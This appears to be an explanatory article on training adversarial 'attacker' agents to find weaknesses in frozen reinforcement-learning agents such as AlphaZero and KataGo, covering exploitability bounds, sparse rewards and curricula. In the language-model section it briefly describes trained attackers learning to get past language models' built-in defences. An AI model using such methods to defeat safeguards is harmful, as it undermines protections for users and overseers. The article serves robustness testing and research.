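# Why trained attackers miss weaknesses in reinforcement learning agents

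## What does a trained attacker's win rate measure?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a reward, and shifts its behaviour towards actions that brought more reward. Agents for two-player games usually learn through self-play, in which they play a very large number of games against copies of themselves and earn a reward for winning. Self-play has produced Go and chess programs far stronger than any human. The usual evidence for that strength is match results.

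Match results show how well an agent does against the opponents it was tested on, but not how well it would do against the opponent best able to beat it. An agent can beat everyone it was tested against and still lose every time to an unusual strategy that none of them use. To look for such a strategy, researchers freeze the agent so that it stops learning, then train a second agent by reinforcement learning to beat it. The frozen agent is the *victim* and the second is the *attacker* (also called an "exploiter" or "adversary" in some papers).

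If the attacker wins often, the victim has a weakness, and the attacker's games show what it is. A low win rate is much harder to interpret, because the victim may have no serious weakness or training may have missed one.

### Best response and exploitability

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each legal move in each situation a player can face. Write $V(\pi)$ for the average result of an attacker with policy $\pi$ against one particular frozen victim. If a win counts 1 and a loss 0, $V(\pi)$ is simply the win rate. The *best response* is the policy that does as well as possible against this one opponent, and its result is

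$$V^* = \max_{\pi} V(\pi).$$

The maximum is over every policy the rules allow, however strange. A best response may be a very weak player in general, as long as it beats this victim.

*Exploitability* compares $V^*$ with the value of the game, $v$, which is what the attacker's side earns when both players play perfectly:

$$\text{exploitability} = V^* - v.$$

A perfect player has an exploitability of zero. If a draw counts as half a win and sides are assigned at random, $v$ is one half. A victim that loses every game to its best response then has an exploitability of one half, which is the maximum.

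Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, use the term in this sense, for one agent's policy, as does *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026), a paper on poker. Much of the literature computes it for a pair of policies instead, one for each seat. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, write $J$ for the first player's average result and define

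$$\text{expl}(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\max_{\pi_1'} J(\pi_1',\pi_2) - \min_{\pi_2'} J(\pi_1,\pi_2')\Big].$$

The pair version is more practical because it doesn't require knowing $v$, which is generally as hard to compute as perfect play. One player's gain is the other's loss, so the values of the two seats cancel in the sum.

In small games, a computer can find the best response exactly. Rudolph and colleagues released code that does this in roughly 30 to 90 seconds for five games with millions of distinct situations each. Go, with about $10^{172}$ possible states, is far too large for the exact calculation, so a trained attacker has to stand in for it. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) found that learning a best response was far slower than calculating it exactly in Leduc poker, a tiny card game, taking 150 seconds instead of 30 microseconds.

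Even an agent's exact exploitability doesn't show how hard its weaknesses are to find. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because the best response beats both every time. They suggest also looking at how much training the attacker needs.

### Why the result is a lower bound

When two agents learn at once, a move that worked earlier may fail once the opponent has changed. Freezing the victim prevents this. The victim's reply probabilities and the rules are then fixed, so if the attacker makes move $a$ in situation $s$, the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of arriving in situation $s'$ stays the same throughout training. The victim has become part of the environment, and the attacker faces a Markov decision process, the standard single-agent problem of reinforcement learning. The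 optimal policy in that problem has the highest $V(\pi)$, which makes it the best response by definition.

Training ends with some policy $\hat\pi$. Since $\hat\pi$ is one of the policies over which the maximum runs,

$$V(\hat\pi) \le V^*,$$

with equality only if $\hat\pi$ is itself a best response. Nothing in this argument depends on how the training went. A poor algorithm, a wrong model of the victim or an early stop can all lower $V(\hat\pi)$, and the inequality still holds. It does require that the attacker see only what a player may see. A poker attacker with a view of the victim's cards could score above $V^*$, which is why Timbers and colleagues keep hidden cards out of the attacker's decisions.

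The highest of several lower bounds is also a lower bound, so testers often train several attackers and keep the best score. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) trains ten attackers for each seat and plays 100,000 evaluation games with each. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) takes the best of three attackers built by different methods. Chance in the evaluation games can still push a measured win rate above its true value. The win rate has a standard error of up to seven percentage points over 50 games and less than 0.2 percentage points over 100,000.

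The bound can lie well below the true value, even for a very simple victim. In two-player poker with fixed bet sizes, the exact value is known. Against a victim that always calls, the best possible attacker wins 2.33 big blinds a hand, summed over both seats (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). The 2020 attacker won 1.61, missing nearly a third of the victim's weakness. The attacker in the conference version of *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) won 2.27 against the same victim.

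This matters most when testers compare victims. Holeček and Lisý treat their figures as comparable only between agents attacked with the same training budget. That is a sensible precaution, but an equal budget does not guarantee an equal shortfall. The 2022 study attacked two Leduc poker victims whose exact exploitability was almost the same, at 1.01 and 1. One always folded, and the other came from a few rounds of a game-solving algorithm. The attacker ended with similar scores against both, but the second was harder to exploit. If training had stopped early, the second would have looked safer than it was. The experiment supports the suggestion to record training effort, and it is also evidence against treating a fixed-budget score as exploitability.

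### Two parts of the shortfall

An attacker's network can express some policies and not others. Let $V_{\text{net}}$ be the best result among the policies it can express, given its size, its inputs and the moves its designers allow it. Then

$$V^* - V(\hat\pi) = \big[V^* - V_{\text{net}}\big] + \big[V_{\text{net}} - V(\hat\pi)\big].$$

Neither bracket can be negative. The game value $v$ does not appear, so the split is the same for win rates and for exploitability.

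The first bracket is the representation gap, which more training cannot close. It is above zero when the attacker's network is too small, when the network lacks the memory or inputs that the winning strategy depends on, or when the designers have removed a move that the strategy needs. Poker researchers, for example, remove moves when they allow only a few bet sizes.

The second bracket is the *optimisation gap*, where the network can express a good enough policy but training does not find it. The attacker may win too rarely to learn much, never reach the positions in which the victim makes mistakes, or settle on a modest exploit and stop exploring. Randomness in the victim's play mostly belongs here too, because it makes the results of training games noisier. But making the victim play more randomly also changes its policy, and therefore $V^*$.

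*Virtual Double Oracle* (2026) makes a similar split for algorithms that gradually add to a set of strategies. Exploitability in the full game equals exploitability by the strategies found so far plus a gap that is never negative. An exact best response would measure that gap, but none is available in large games.

Without it, the two parts are hard to tell apart even when the total is known. In Leduc poker against a random victim, the 2020 attacker got 99.6% of the best response's winnings when it used a table with a separate estimate for every situation, and 85.9% when it used a neural network. A table can express any policy and a network may not be able to, but much of the missing 14% was probably due to training, because the 2022 attacker also used a network and reached 98% against a random victim in the same game. Other details of the attack may have changed as well.

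In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) attacked their own agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, then repeated the attack with hidden layers four times as large. The score did not rise, and they concluded that network capacity had not been the limit. The result fits that conclusion but doesn't establish it, because the larger network had the same kind of training and both may have stopped at the same inferior exploit.

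### How attackers learn

Most attackers learn by one of two families of method. In policy-gradient training, a network with parameters $\theta$ turns the current situation into a probability for each move. The attacker plays a batch of games by drawing moves from those probabilities. If a game ended better than expected, the update makes its moves more likely, and if worse, less likely. In the simplest version the direction of the update is

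$$\nabla_\theta V = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,(R - b)\Big],$$

where $R$ is the result of the game and $b$ the result the attacker had come to expect. Widely used variants such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) also limit how far one update can move the policy, and usually reward some randomness so that the attacker keeps trying different moves. The method learns from the games it has played and from nothing else.

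Tree search with a learned network adds planning before each move. The network has two outputs, a prior probability $p$ for each move and an estimate of who will win. Starting from the current position, the search walks down a tree of possible continuations, and at each of its own turns takes the move $c$ with the highest

$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\, p(c)\, \frac{\sqrt{N - 1}}{1 + n(c)}.$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average estimate of the positions examined beyond that move, $n(c)$ is their number, $N$ is the size of the whole subtree at that point, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the search favours moves it has neglected. When the walk leaves the known tree, the search adds the new position, gets an estimate from the network and updates the averages. After a set number of *visits*, also called simulations, the attacker plays a move the search has examined often. Training then moves the network's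 move probabilities towards the visit counts and its estimate towards the actual result, so the next search starts from better guesses. An ordinary search assumes that the opponent will choose its best reply. An attacker's search can do better by drawing the replies from the victim's network, which lets it plan to exploit the victim's mistakes.

### The attacks on AlphaZero and KataGo

Timbers and colleagues built their attacker on this kind of search and used it against their own copies of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program. In 2020 it learned to exploit how computer rules score dead stones, and it beat the Go victim at every search setting they tried. In chess, it found no weakness once the victim had trained beyond an early stage.

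The 2022 study attacked two Go victims that differed in how their value networks had learned, each searching 800 simulations a move. The attacker won roughly 20% of games against one and 40% against the other, and the study called the first less exploitable. Training with a *curriculum*, in which the victim barely searched at first and then searched more in stages, raised the win rates to around 90%. Wang and colleagues read the published curve as showing 90% against a victim without search and 65% at 800 simulations. On either reading, the first attackers won far less often than the later ones, so the difference between 20% and 40% is weak evidence about which victim was more exploitable.

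Wang and colleagues chose KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Their attacker makes only legal moves. It can query the victim's network on any position but cannot see the weights, and it starts from a random network of its own. They published two attackers:

- The *pass-adversary* induces KataGo to pass too early, which ends the game while the attacker is ahead under computer scoring. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search.
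- The *cyclic-adversary*, which they trained after blocking the first exploit, captures a large ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits a move, a setting they rate well above the best human players.

Human amateurs beat both attackers. This helps interpret the win rate, because an attacker could also win often by simply being better at Go than KataGo. Wang and colleagues therefore recorded how much computation the attacks used alongside the win rate. They also looked for a sign of a specific weakness, a circular pattern in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker.

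### A toy game

A small invented game illustrates the arithmetic of failed attacks. The attacker makes eight moves, each chosen from four options. It remembers its own moves, and its only reward is 1 at the end if it wins. The victim is frozen, so its behavior is part of the game's rules.

Exactly one of the $4^8 = 65{,}536$ possible sequences always wins. A different first move, followed by one particular second move, wins 30% of the time whatever the attacker plays afterwards, because the victim's replies are partly random. That opening covers 4,096 sequences, and the remaining 61,439 always lose. The best response plays the winning sequence, so $V^*$ is 100%.

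Suppose an attacker settles on the opening that wins 30% of the time. If its network can express the winning sequence, the entire 70-point shortfall is optimisation gap, and better training could recover it. If the attacker instead lacks an option that the winning sequence needs and the opening does not, 30% is the best result it can express, and the entire shortfall is representation gap. The measured win rate is 30% in both cases.

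## What happens when the attacker never wins a game?

If an attacker loses every evaluation game, its win rate shows only that $V^* \ge 0$, which is true of any victim. To interpret that result, a tester has to look at the training games. If the attacker lost all of those too, it had almost nothing to learn from, and its score reflects the training method more than the victim.

The attacker is rewarded only for winning, and it wins so rarely that almost every game gives it the same reward. Researchers call this kind of reward sparse. Deep reinforcement learning usually fails when rewards are sparse, according to *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022), a survey of methods that add other rewards.

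### Why the update vanishes

The factor $R - b$ in the policy-gradient update, a game's result minus the expected one, is the advantage. Suppose the attacker plays a batch of 1,000 games and loses them all, so that $R = 0$ every time. If $b$ is the average result of the batch, then $b = 0$ as well, and the update is

$$\frac{1}{1000}\sum_{i=1}^{1000}\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})\,(0 - 0) = 0.$$

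The parameters stay where they were, so the attacker plays the next batch with the same policy as the last.

In practice $b$ often comes from a second network, the value network, which starts with arbitrary predictions. If it predicts 0.4 in every situation, every game has an advantage of −0.4, and the update makes every move the attacker just played a little less likely. These pushes cancel on average. The probabilities of the legal moves in a situation always sum to one, so

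$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0,$$

and multiplying by −0.4 doesn't change that. A single batch can still shift the policy, because it contains a finite sample of moves, but the shift is noise.

If the attacker has some small probability $p$ of winning, the exact gradient is no longer zero. Since $R$ is 1 in won games and 0 in the rest, and the baseline drops out on average,

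$$\nabla_\theta V = p \cdot \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \,\Big|\, \text{win}\Big].$$

The gradient shrinks in proportion to $p$. In training, the attacker goes through many batches in a row with no useful gradient before a rare batch includes a win.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a related result for a language model that writes an output of $L$ tokens and then receives a reward. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward across the outputs the model might write, then

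$$\lVert \nabla_\theta V \rVert \le 6L\gamma\,\sigma^{2/3},$$

where $\gamma$ measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its parameters. The average reward doesn't appear in the bound. A model that always fails therefore gets as little gradient as a model that always succeeds. The result carries over to PPO. In their experiments, a higher learning rate or a bonus for randomness was not enough to fix the problem. The bonus has an obvious drawback for an attacker that never wins. It is then the only part of the objective that pushes the policy in a consistent direction, and that direction is towards random play.

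### What the value network learns

Training fits the value network to the results of the attacker's games. If all of those are losses, the best fit is to predict zero for every position. This prediction is accurate, because the attacker loses from all of them with its current policy. But it gives the attacker no way to tell a hopeless position from one that a better player would win.

For a plain policy-gradient attacker this does little further harm. When a first win does come, the expected result is near zero, so the winning moves get an advantage of almost one. An attacker that uses tree search depends on the value network much more. When all the value estimates are equal, only the prior probabilities $p(c)$ and visit counts $n(c)$ guide the search, which keeps choosing the move with the highest

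$$\frac{p(c)}{1 + n(c)}.$$

When the attacker never wins, the visit counts settle in proportion to the network's prior probabilities. Training moves the network's probabilities towards those counts, so apart from any noise the designers add to encourage exploration, the network learns roughly the probabilities it already had.

A search can overcome this problem by reaching the end of a game, where it uses the actual result instead of the network's estimate. That helps only when a win is a few moves away.

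### How long the first win takes

Take the toy game and remove the opening that wins 30% of the time. One of the 65,536 move sequences now wins and all the others lose. An untrained attacker that picks each move at random wins with probability $p = 1/65{,}536$ per game. The chance that it plays $n$ games without a single win is

$$(1 - p)^n \approx e^{-n/65{,}536}.$$

| Training games | Chance of no win at all |
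|---|---|
| 10,000 | 86% |
| 45,000 | 50% |
| 65,536 | 37% |
| 196,000 | 5% |

A tester who stopped after 10,000 games would usually see no wins, even though the right eight moves beat the victim every time. Doubling the game to 16 moves would raise the average wait for a win from 65,536 games to about 4.3 billion. Razin and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work in which the gradient can also shrink exponentially with the length of the task when rewards are sparse.

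The toy game also shows how loose the paper's bound is when wins are this rare. For an attacker that stores its move preferences in a table, the bound allows a gradient of length up to 1.2, but the actual length is about 0.00004.

Search lets the attacker get its first win sooner. When four moves remain, an attacker with 800 visits a move can examine all $4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340$ continuations. It needs luck only to get the first four moves right, which happens once in 256 games. Search helps much less in chess, where a typical position has around 30 legal moves. There, 800 visits are too few to cover every sequence of two attacker moves, even with only one victim reply to each move.

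One win may also not be enough. Suppose the update after the first win raises the probability of each correct move from 25% to 30%. The attacker now wins about once in 15,000 games, since $0.3^8 \approx 0.000066$. That is over four times as often as before, but the attacker still has about a 50% chance of winning none of the next 10,000 games, and noise from other updates can undo the gain during those games. If a second and third win come soon enough, each makes the next more likely and progress speeds up.

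*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measured such a threshold in small language models trained on a puzzle game. The training method has the model make a group of attempts at the same problem and compares each attempt with the others. When the right action was rare, the model in each training run learned it everywhere or not at all. The expected number of groups containing a win, which can be calculated before training, predicted which runs would succeed. Runs with about 35 expected groups had even odds. In the toy game, an attacker playing at random would need 2.3 million games to expect 35 wins. That figure is only an illustration, because the threshold in the experiments shifted with the learning rate, the optimiser and the size of the model. Still, it suggests that a training budget just long enough for one lucky win is probably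 too short.

### The 2020 chess attack

The 2020 version of *Approximate Exploitability* contains what looks like a real case of this failure. Timbers and colleagues saved copies of their chess victim, called checkpoints, throughout its training. Their attacker learned to beat the checkpoint saved after 50,000 minibatches (updates on 2,048 positions each), but it beat none of those saved after 100,000 or more. Three separate runs gave similar results. Timbers and colleagues blamed a lack of signal, saying that the attacker never found a first exploit and so had no wins to learn from.

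This result counts as a failure of the attack only if the later checkpoints were beatable, and they almost certainly were. According to the main text, the victim with search beat level 5 of Stockfish, a chess program with adjustable strength, but nothing stronger. Without search, its network could not beat even level 0, the weakest. The victim could in principle have drawn the games it didn't win, but a program of this standard would lose regularly to Stockfish at full strength. The rules allow an attacker to play as Stockfish does, so $V^*$ was high.

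The paper is inconsistent about the victim's strength. An appendix rates it as roughly comparable to level 0 and describes a test that gave both players a tenth of a second per move, which suggests that the victim was searching. The main text and the appendix also disagree on whether the victim trained for 400,000 or 550,000 minibatches. Neither inconsistency is evidence that the victim was unbeatable. If the appendix is right, the attacker's failure is more striking, because it could have won with ordinary competent chess, without finding an obscure weakness.

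A network that is too small is also unlikely to explain the attacker's failure. The attacker used the published AlphaZero settings, and the victim used the same settings with a few changes. A network like the victim's can express the victim's policy, and a copy of the victim would score about half the points against the original. An attacker that cannot win at all does much worse than that, so most of the shortfall was optimisation gap.

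It is still unclear why the optimisation failed. The attacker may have settled for draws. It received 0 for a loss, half a point for a draw and 1 for a win, so if some of its early games were draws, its rewards varied and the update did not vanish. It would then have learned to draw more often, and might have stopped improving there. Draws were a problem even in an easier case, where the chess attacker drew roughly 10% of its games against a victim that moved at random. A record of wins, draws and losses from the start of training would distinguish the two explanations. It would show almost nothing but losses if the attacker lacked a learning signal, and a rising share of draws if it had settled for them.

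Too little training is harder to distinguish from a lack of signal. The chess experiments ran for about a day, using 64 specialised chips to play games and four for learning. In the Go experiments, the attacker took much longer to find an exploit when the victim searched more, so a chess attack stopped after a day might have been stopped too early. But if the attacker had not yet won a game, the two explanations describe the same problem. They differ only if the attacker was already improving when the run ended.

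The attacker may also have failed because its training settings were poor. Timbers and colleagues did not tune them for these attacks because of the cost, and apart from fixing bugs, they reported the first runs for each experimental setup. The three matching runs make bad luck less likely, but poor settings would have affected all three. The attacker did succeed against the 50,000-minibatch checkpoint, which rules out a fault that stopped it from learning chess altogether.

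The Go attack in the same paper fits the lack-of-signal explanation well. The Go victim was strong enough to beat two established Go programs in every game, but the scoring exploit only required the attacker to keep playing until the board was almost full and then pass. A clumsy player can reach that kind of ending by accident, whereas checkmating a competent opponent takes a long series of good moves. An untrained attacker's progress depends on how often near-random play wins, and a stronger victim can lose to such play more often than a weaker one.

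A lack of signal is therefore the most plausible cause of the chess result, but the experiment doesn't establish this. Timbers and colleagues proposed starting the attacker from a network that had already learned from the victim's self-play games. That would have been a useful test, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the chess experiment that includes it.

### The same failure in language models

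Recent work on language models shows the same flat line. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, describes a run whose reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 updates because the model failed every attempt at a task far beyond its ability. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tried several recent training methods on a graph problem. None worked when the model never produced a correct answer, but adding easier problems did. The closest parallel to a failed attack on a game-playing agent comes from *PISmith*, in which Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained attackers against language models with built-in defences. With standard training, almost every attempt failed and the average reward stayed near zero. The study also included a control that the chess experiment lacked, a modified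 attacker, which succeeded against the same victim. The first attacker had therefore failed because of its training rather than the strength of the defence. Unlike an attacker that never wins, though, it did succeed occasionally, and it did poorly partly because it fixated on those few successes and stopped trying anything else.

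## How can an attacker that never wins be got started?

If an attacker loses every training game, a tester can make wins more likely by using weaker victims, better starting weights or starting positions close to a win. The tester can also give the attacker something to learn from its losses, such as extra prediction tasks or intermediate rewards. These changes apply only during training. The tester still measures the final win rate against the original victim from the normal starting position, so that rate remains a lower bound on $V^*$.

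### Training against weaker victims first

In a curriculum, the attacker first trains against a victim weak enough to lose to nearly random play. Once the attacker's win rate passes a threshold, the tester swaps in a stronger victim. At each new stage, the attacker continues from the weights it has already learned instead of random ones, which is called a *warm start*.

Take the toy game with a single winning sequence and no 30% opening. Suppose the tester also has three weaker victims, which lose as soon as the attacker has played the first two, four or six moves of that sequence. A random attacker gets two moves right once in 16 games, so it waits about 16 games for its first win against the weakest victim. If it then learns those two moves, it needs only two more to beat the next victim, which takes another 16 games on average. The four stages together take about $4 \times 16 = 64$ games,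 compared with 65,536 for a direct attack. Finer stages would shorten the wait further:

| Victims in the curriculum | New moves per stage | Expected wait for first wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (direct attack) | 8 | 65,536 games |
| 2 | 4 | 512 games |
| 4 | 2 | 64 games |
| 8 | 1 | 32 games |

These figures assume that one win is enough to learn a stage perfectly. Training in stages still saves games under more realistic assumptions. If the tester promotes the attacker as soon as it wins half its games, the attacker enters each later stage playing the earlier moves correctly only half the time. The wait for a win at those stages doubles to 32 games, and the total rises to 112. If the attacker needed 35 wins at every stage and won only at the random rate, the total would be 2,240 games, while a direct attacker would need 2.3 million games to expect 35 wins.

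A curriculum also keeps the results of training games varied. An attacker that wins with probability $p$ gets a reward with standard deviation

$$\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)},$$

which is zero when it never wins and largest when it wins half the time. The gradient bound of Razin and colleagues depends on this quantity. Moving up at a win rate of 50% therefore takes the attacker away from a victim just when the results are most varied, but the exploit is still unreliable at that point. Waiting for 75% costs little, since $\sigma$ falls only from 0.50 to 0.43. Waiting much longer risks perfecting a trick that works only on the weaker victim.

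That risk is serious, because a curriculum of unsuitable victims can be much worse than none. The calculation for the toy game assumed that the moves that beat each weak victim are also the first moves needed to beat the strong one. Suppose instead that the weakest victim loses to a different pair of opening moves. The attacker learns that pair, and its probability of playing each of the two moves it will need later falls to 1%. It then plays both in one game in 10,000 and beats the second victim in one game in 160,000, whereas an untrained attacker would beat that victim in one game in 256.

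### The Go curriculum of 2022

The curriculum that Timbers and colleagues used against AlphaZero varied only the victim's search. They trained the attacker against a victim with one simulation a move, then raised the number to 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800, keeping the attacker's weights each time. The direct attacks at 800 simulations had ended with win rates of about 20% and 40%. Even if the curriculum attacker reached only the 65% that Wang and colleagues read from the graph, rather than the reported 90%, its win rate was 25 to 45 percentage points higher than theirs.

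It is not clear that the ordering of the victims produced this gain. The curriculum had seven stages, and the paper describes no direct attack with the same total amount of training. If every stage had as many games as a direct attack, the curriculum attacker played seven times as many. The extra cost would be smaller than that suggests, because weak victims are cheap to run. The seven stages add up to

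$$1 + 10 + 50 + 100 + 200 + 400 + 800 = 1{,}561$$

victim simulations per move, about twice the 800 of the direct attack. The attacker's own search and the updates to its network would still cost seven times as much.

Extra games alone can make a large difference. In the toy game, a direct attacker has a 14% chance of at least one win in 10,000 games and a 66% chance in 70,000. The Go attack in the 2020 version of *Approximate Exploitability* is also some evidence for this explanation, because it needed only more training, not a curriculum, to beat victims that searched more. A direct attack with the same number of games and the same computation as the curriculum would separate the effect of extra games from that of the curriculum. Presenting the seven victims in random order would be a second useful control.

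By the end, the direct attackers were also winning at least a fifth of their games, so they had plenty of wins to learn from. They may have been slow to get their first wins and then run out of time, or settled on a weaker exploit than the curriculum attacker found. The result is good evidence that the direct attacks fell well short of $V^*$, but weaker evidence that a curriculum can teach an attacker to win when direct training produces no wins at all.

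### The KataGo curriculum

KataGo's developers have published networks from throughout its training, so Wang and colleagues' curriculum could move through successively later checkpoints and then increase the victim's search.

For the pass-adversary, the curriculum ran through six checkpoints, all without search, and moved to the next whenever the attacker won more than half its games. To save computation, Wang and colleagues began with a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. Although that network was already strong, a random attacker must have been able to win some early games against it by chance, which fits an exploit that needs little skill at Go.

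The cyclic-adversary had a longer curriculum of 28 stages, with the defence against the passing trick switched on throughout:

| Stages | Victim | Win rate needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| 1–11 | Eleven checkpoints, from an early network with 6 blocks of layers to the latest with 40, all without search | 50% |
| 12–28 | The latest network, with search rising from 2 to 131,072 visits a move, roughly doubling each time | 75% |

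The ordering put the games that needed the least computation first. The whole attack took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, but less than 2% as many games, because the victims near the end searched so heavily. An attacker saved after about half of the attack's computation already won 94% of games against the latest network at 4,096 visits. The remaining training raised that only to 95.7%.

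### Learning from lost games

Wang and colleagues credit another feature of KataGo's training with helping the attacker through its early losses. Besides a move probability and an estimate of who will win, the network makes several other predictions, including the opponent's next move and which player will own each point of the board. Training adds the errors in these predictions to the usual ones:

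$$L = L_{\text{value}} + L_{\text{policy}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{auxiliary}}.$$

The last term is an *auxiliary loss*, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. If the attacker loses every game, $L_{\text{value}}$ soon stops providing a training signal, but the auxiliary loss continues to provide one. Each lost game on a full-sized board comes with 361 ownership labels, one for each point, which vary within and between games. To predict them, the network has to learn which groups of stones survive and which die. It makes all its predictions from shared layers, so its estimate of who will win can use this knowledge once wins begin to appear.

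Auxiliary losses help indirectly, because the attacker does not use the auxiliary predictions to choose its moves. Even if the network predicts that a group will die, the attacker won't learn to save it until a win, or a search that reaches a win, links living groups to a better result. The losses therefore prepare the network to learn quickly from its first wins but don't produce those wins. The paper's main text reports no attack without the auxiliary losses and none without the curriculum, so the contribution of each is unknown.

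### Whether weak victims share the strong victim's flaws

Wang and colleagues also concluded from their KataGo experiments that different checkpoints have weaknesses of their own. When they tested saved versions of the cyclic-adversary against different checkpoints, an attack that worked on the earliest victim did poorly against the middle and latest ones. An attack on the latest victim worked well against the middle one but not the earliest.

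The curriculum succeeded anyway, possibly because neighbouring checkpoints were more alike than distant ones, so the attacker could adjust its exploit at each step. The attacker may instead have carried over general skills, such as keeping its stones alive, and found a new exploit when the old one stopped working. Either way, large jumps between victims are risky, and an attacker that fails at the last stage of a curriculum may be repeating an exploit that worked on earlier victims but doesn't work on the final one.

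A study of rare accidents used weaker versions of an agent much more directly. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) looked for starting conditions that make a trained agent fail. One agent drove a simulated car and failed if it hit a wall. The other kept a simulated human body standing and failed if the body fell. The tester chose only the shape of the track or the initial pose, so the attack was a single move, with a reward of 1 if the agent failed.

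The standing agent fell roughly once in 110,000 attempts after training on 300,000, so its failures were about as rare as wins in the toy game. Learning to predict these falls from the final agent alone would have taken far more attempts than training the agent had. Earlier versions of the agent fell much more often, so Uesato and colleagues used records from the whole of training to train a network that predicts the probability of failure, $f(x, \theta)$, from the starting condition $x$ and a description $\theta$ of the agent's version, mainly how long it had trained. To find a failure in the final agent, they drew many starting conditions at random, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted probability, and repeated this until the agent failed.

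| Agent | Random testing, median | With the failure predictor, median | Median reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 attempts | 5 attempts | 198 times |
| Standing | 110,000 attempts | 33 attempts | 3,100 times |

The attempt counts in the table exclude the records from training, which the tester already had. The search was 27 times faster for driving and 61 times faster for standing, including the time to train the predictor.

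A simplified case in the paper explains why the method can work. Suppose the failure probability is a product,

$$f(x,\theta) = g(x)\,h(\theta),$$

where $g$ is the difficulty of the starting condition and $h$ the weakness of the agent. If an early agent fails $r$ times as often as the final one, its records contain $r$ times as many failures from which to learn $g$. The predictor may get $h$ badly wrong for the final agent, but this doesn't matter for the search. It multiplies every prediction by the same factor and leaves the ranking of starting conditions unchanged.

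Reusing the exact conditions of early failures was less reliable than learning the general pattern of difficult conditions. Uesato and colleagues also tried rerunning the final agent on the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. This often beat random testing for the standing agent, but in one case it found no failures. For driving, the test could generate fewer than 20 of the recorded tracks, and none of them made the final agent crash.

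The product form fails if the final agent's weaknesses are nothing like those of its predecessors, a case in which Uesato and colleagues say their method is insufficient. A difficult pose is probably difficult for every version of a standing agent, but a Go exploit depends on how one particular network misjudges a position, and later training can remove that error or create a new one. This may explain why early failures were a good guide to the final agent's weaknesses in Uesato and colleagues' experiments, while early exploits were a poor guide in Go.

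### Starting from trained weights

A tester can also skip the weakest victims and give the attacker some competence from the start. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, used this approach. Its developers trained *main agents* to play well and *main exploiters* to beat the latest main agent. An agent that plays randomly has almost no chance against a competent StarCraft player, so the agents began by imitating people, using roughly a million recorded games according to *Minimax Exploiter* (Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues, 2024).

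If an AlphaStar exploiter won too rarely against the current main agent, it switched to earlier versions that it could beat more often, so it still had wins to learn from. Once an exploiter had succeeded or run out of time, the developers reset it to the imitation weights so that its next attack did not begin from the habits of the last one. The main agents kept learning throughout, so the exploiters faced a changing victim rather than a frozen one.

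Starting weights can determine which weakness an attacker finds. Wang and colleagues gave an attacker the weights of an early KataGo checkpoint instead of random ones and trained it against the latest network with the defence against early passing. It won by setting up a *seki*, a standoff in which whichever player moves first loses stones. KataGo should have passed, but the defence usually prevented this, so it had to play the losing move. The attacker lost to the same network when the defence was removed. The cyclic-adversary, which began from random weights, found an exploit that worked with and without the defence. This is only one comparison, but it supports trying more than one set of starting weights.

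Wang and colleagues preferred a random start in their main attacks for two reasons. Their attacker was not allowed to see the victim's weights, and they thought a random network would explore more and be less likely to become just a stronger Go player. A developer testing its own agent can see the weights, but the second reason still applies.

Timbers and colleagues proposed starting their failed chess attack from a network trained on the victim's self-play games, which would give the attacker's search useful value estimates from the beginning. But those games may not include the positions that the victim misjudges. In the 2020 Go attack, the victim's value network predicted a certain win for the victim just before the pass that lost the game. If an attacker started with the same estimate, training would first have to correct it.

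An old exploit can be a good starting point against a repaired victim. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training it on positions from the cyclic attack. The existing cyclic-adversary then won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network that searched with 32 visits per move. It won 119 of 2,050 games, or about 6%, against the same network at 11 visits, so it still had some wins to learn from at an easier setting. Wang and colleagues continued training the attacker against the repaired networks, using about half as much computation as the original attack. It then won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits with a modified version of the same exploit, which showed that the network had still been vulnerable when the old attacker lost all 50 games.

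### Starting near the end of a winning line

A curriculum can keep the victim at full strength and change the starting position instead. In the toy game, the tester first plays six moves of the winning sequence and leaves the attacker to find the last two. Later stages start after four correct moves, then after two, and finally from the beginning. Each stage takes about 16 games, so the expected wait is again $4 \times 16 = 64$ games.

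Every win now comes against the real victim, so the method doesn't depend on weaker victims having related flaws. The value network also learns to judge later positions first. By the time the attacker starts from move four, the network already rates the position after move six as good, so the attacker gets useful guidance before the game ends.

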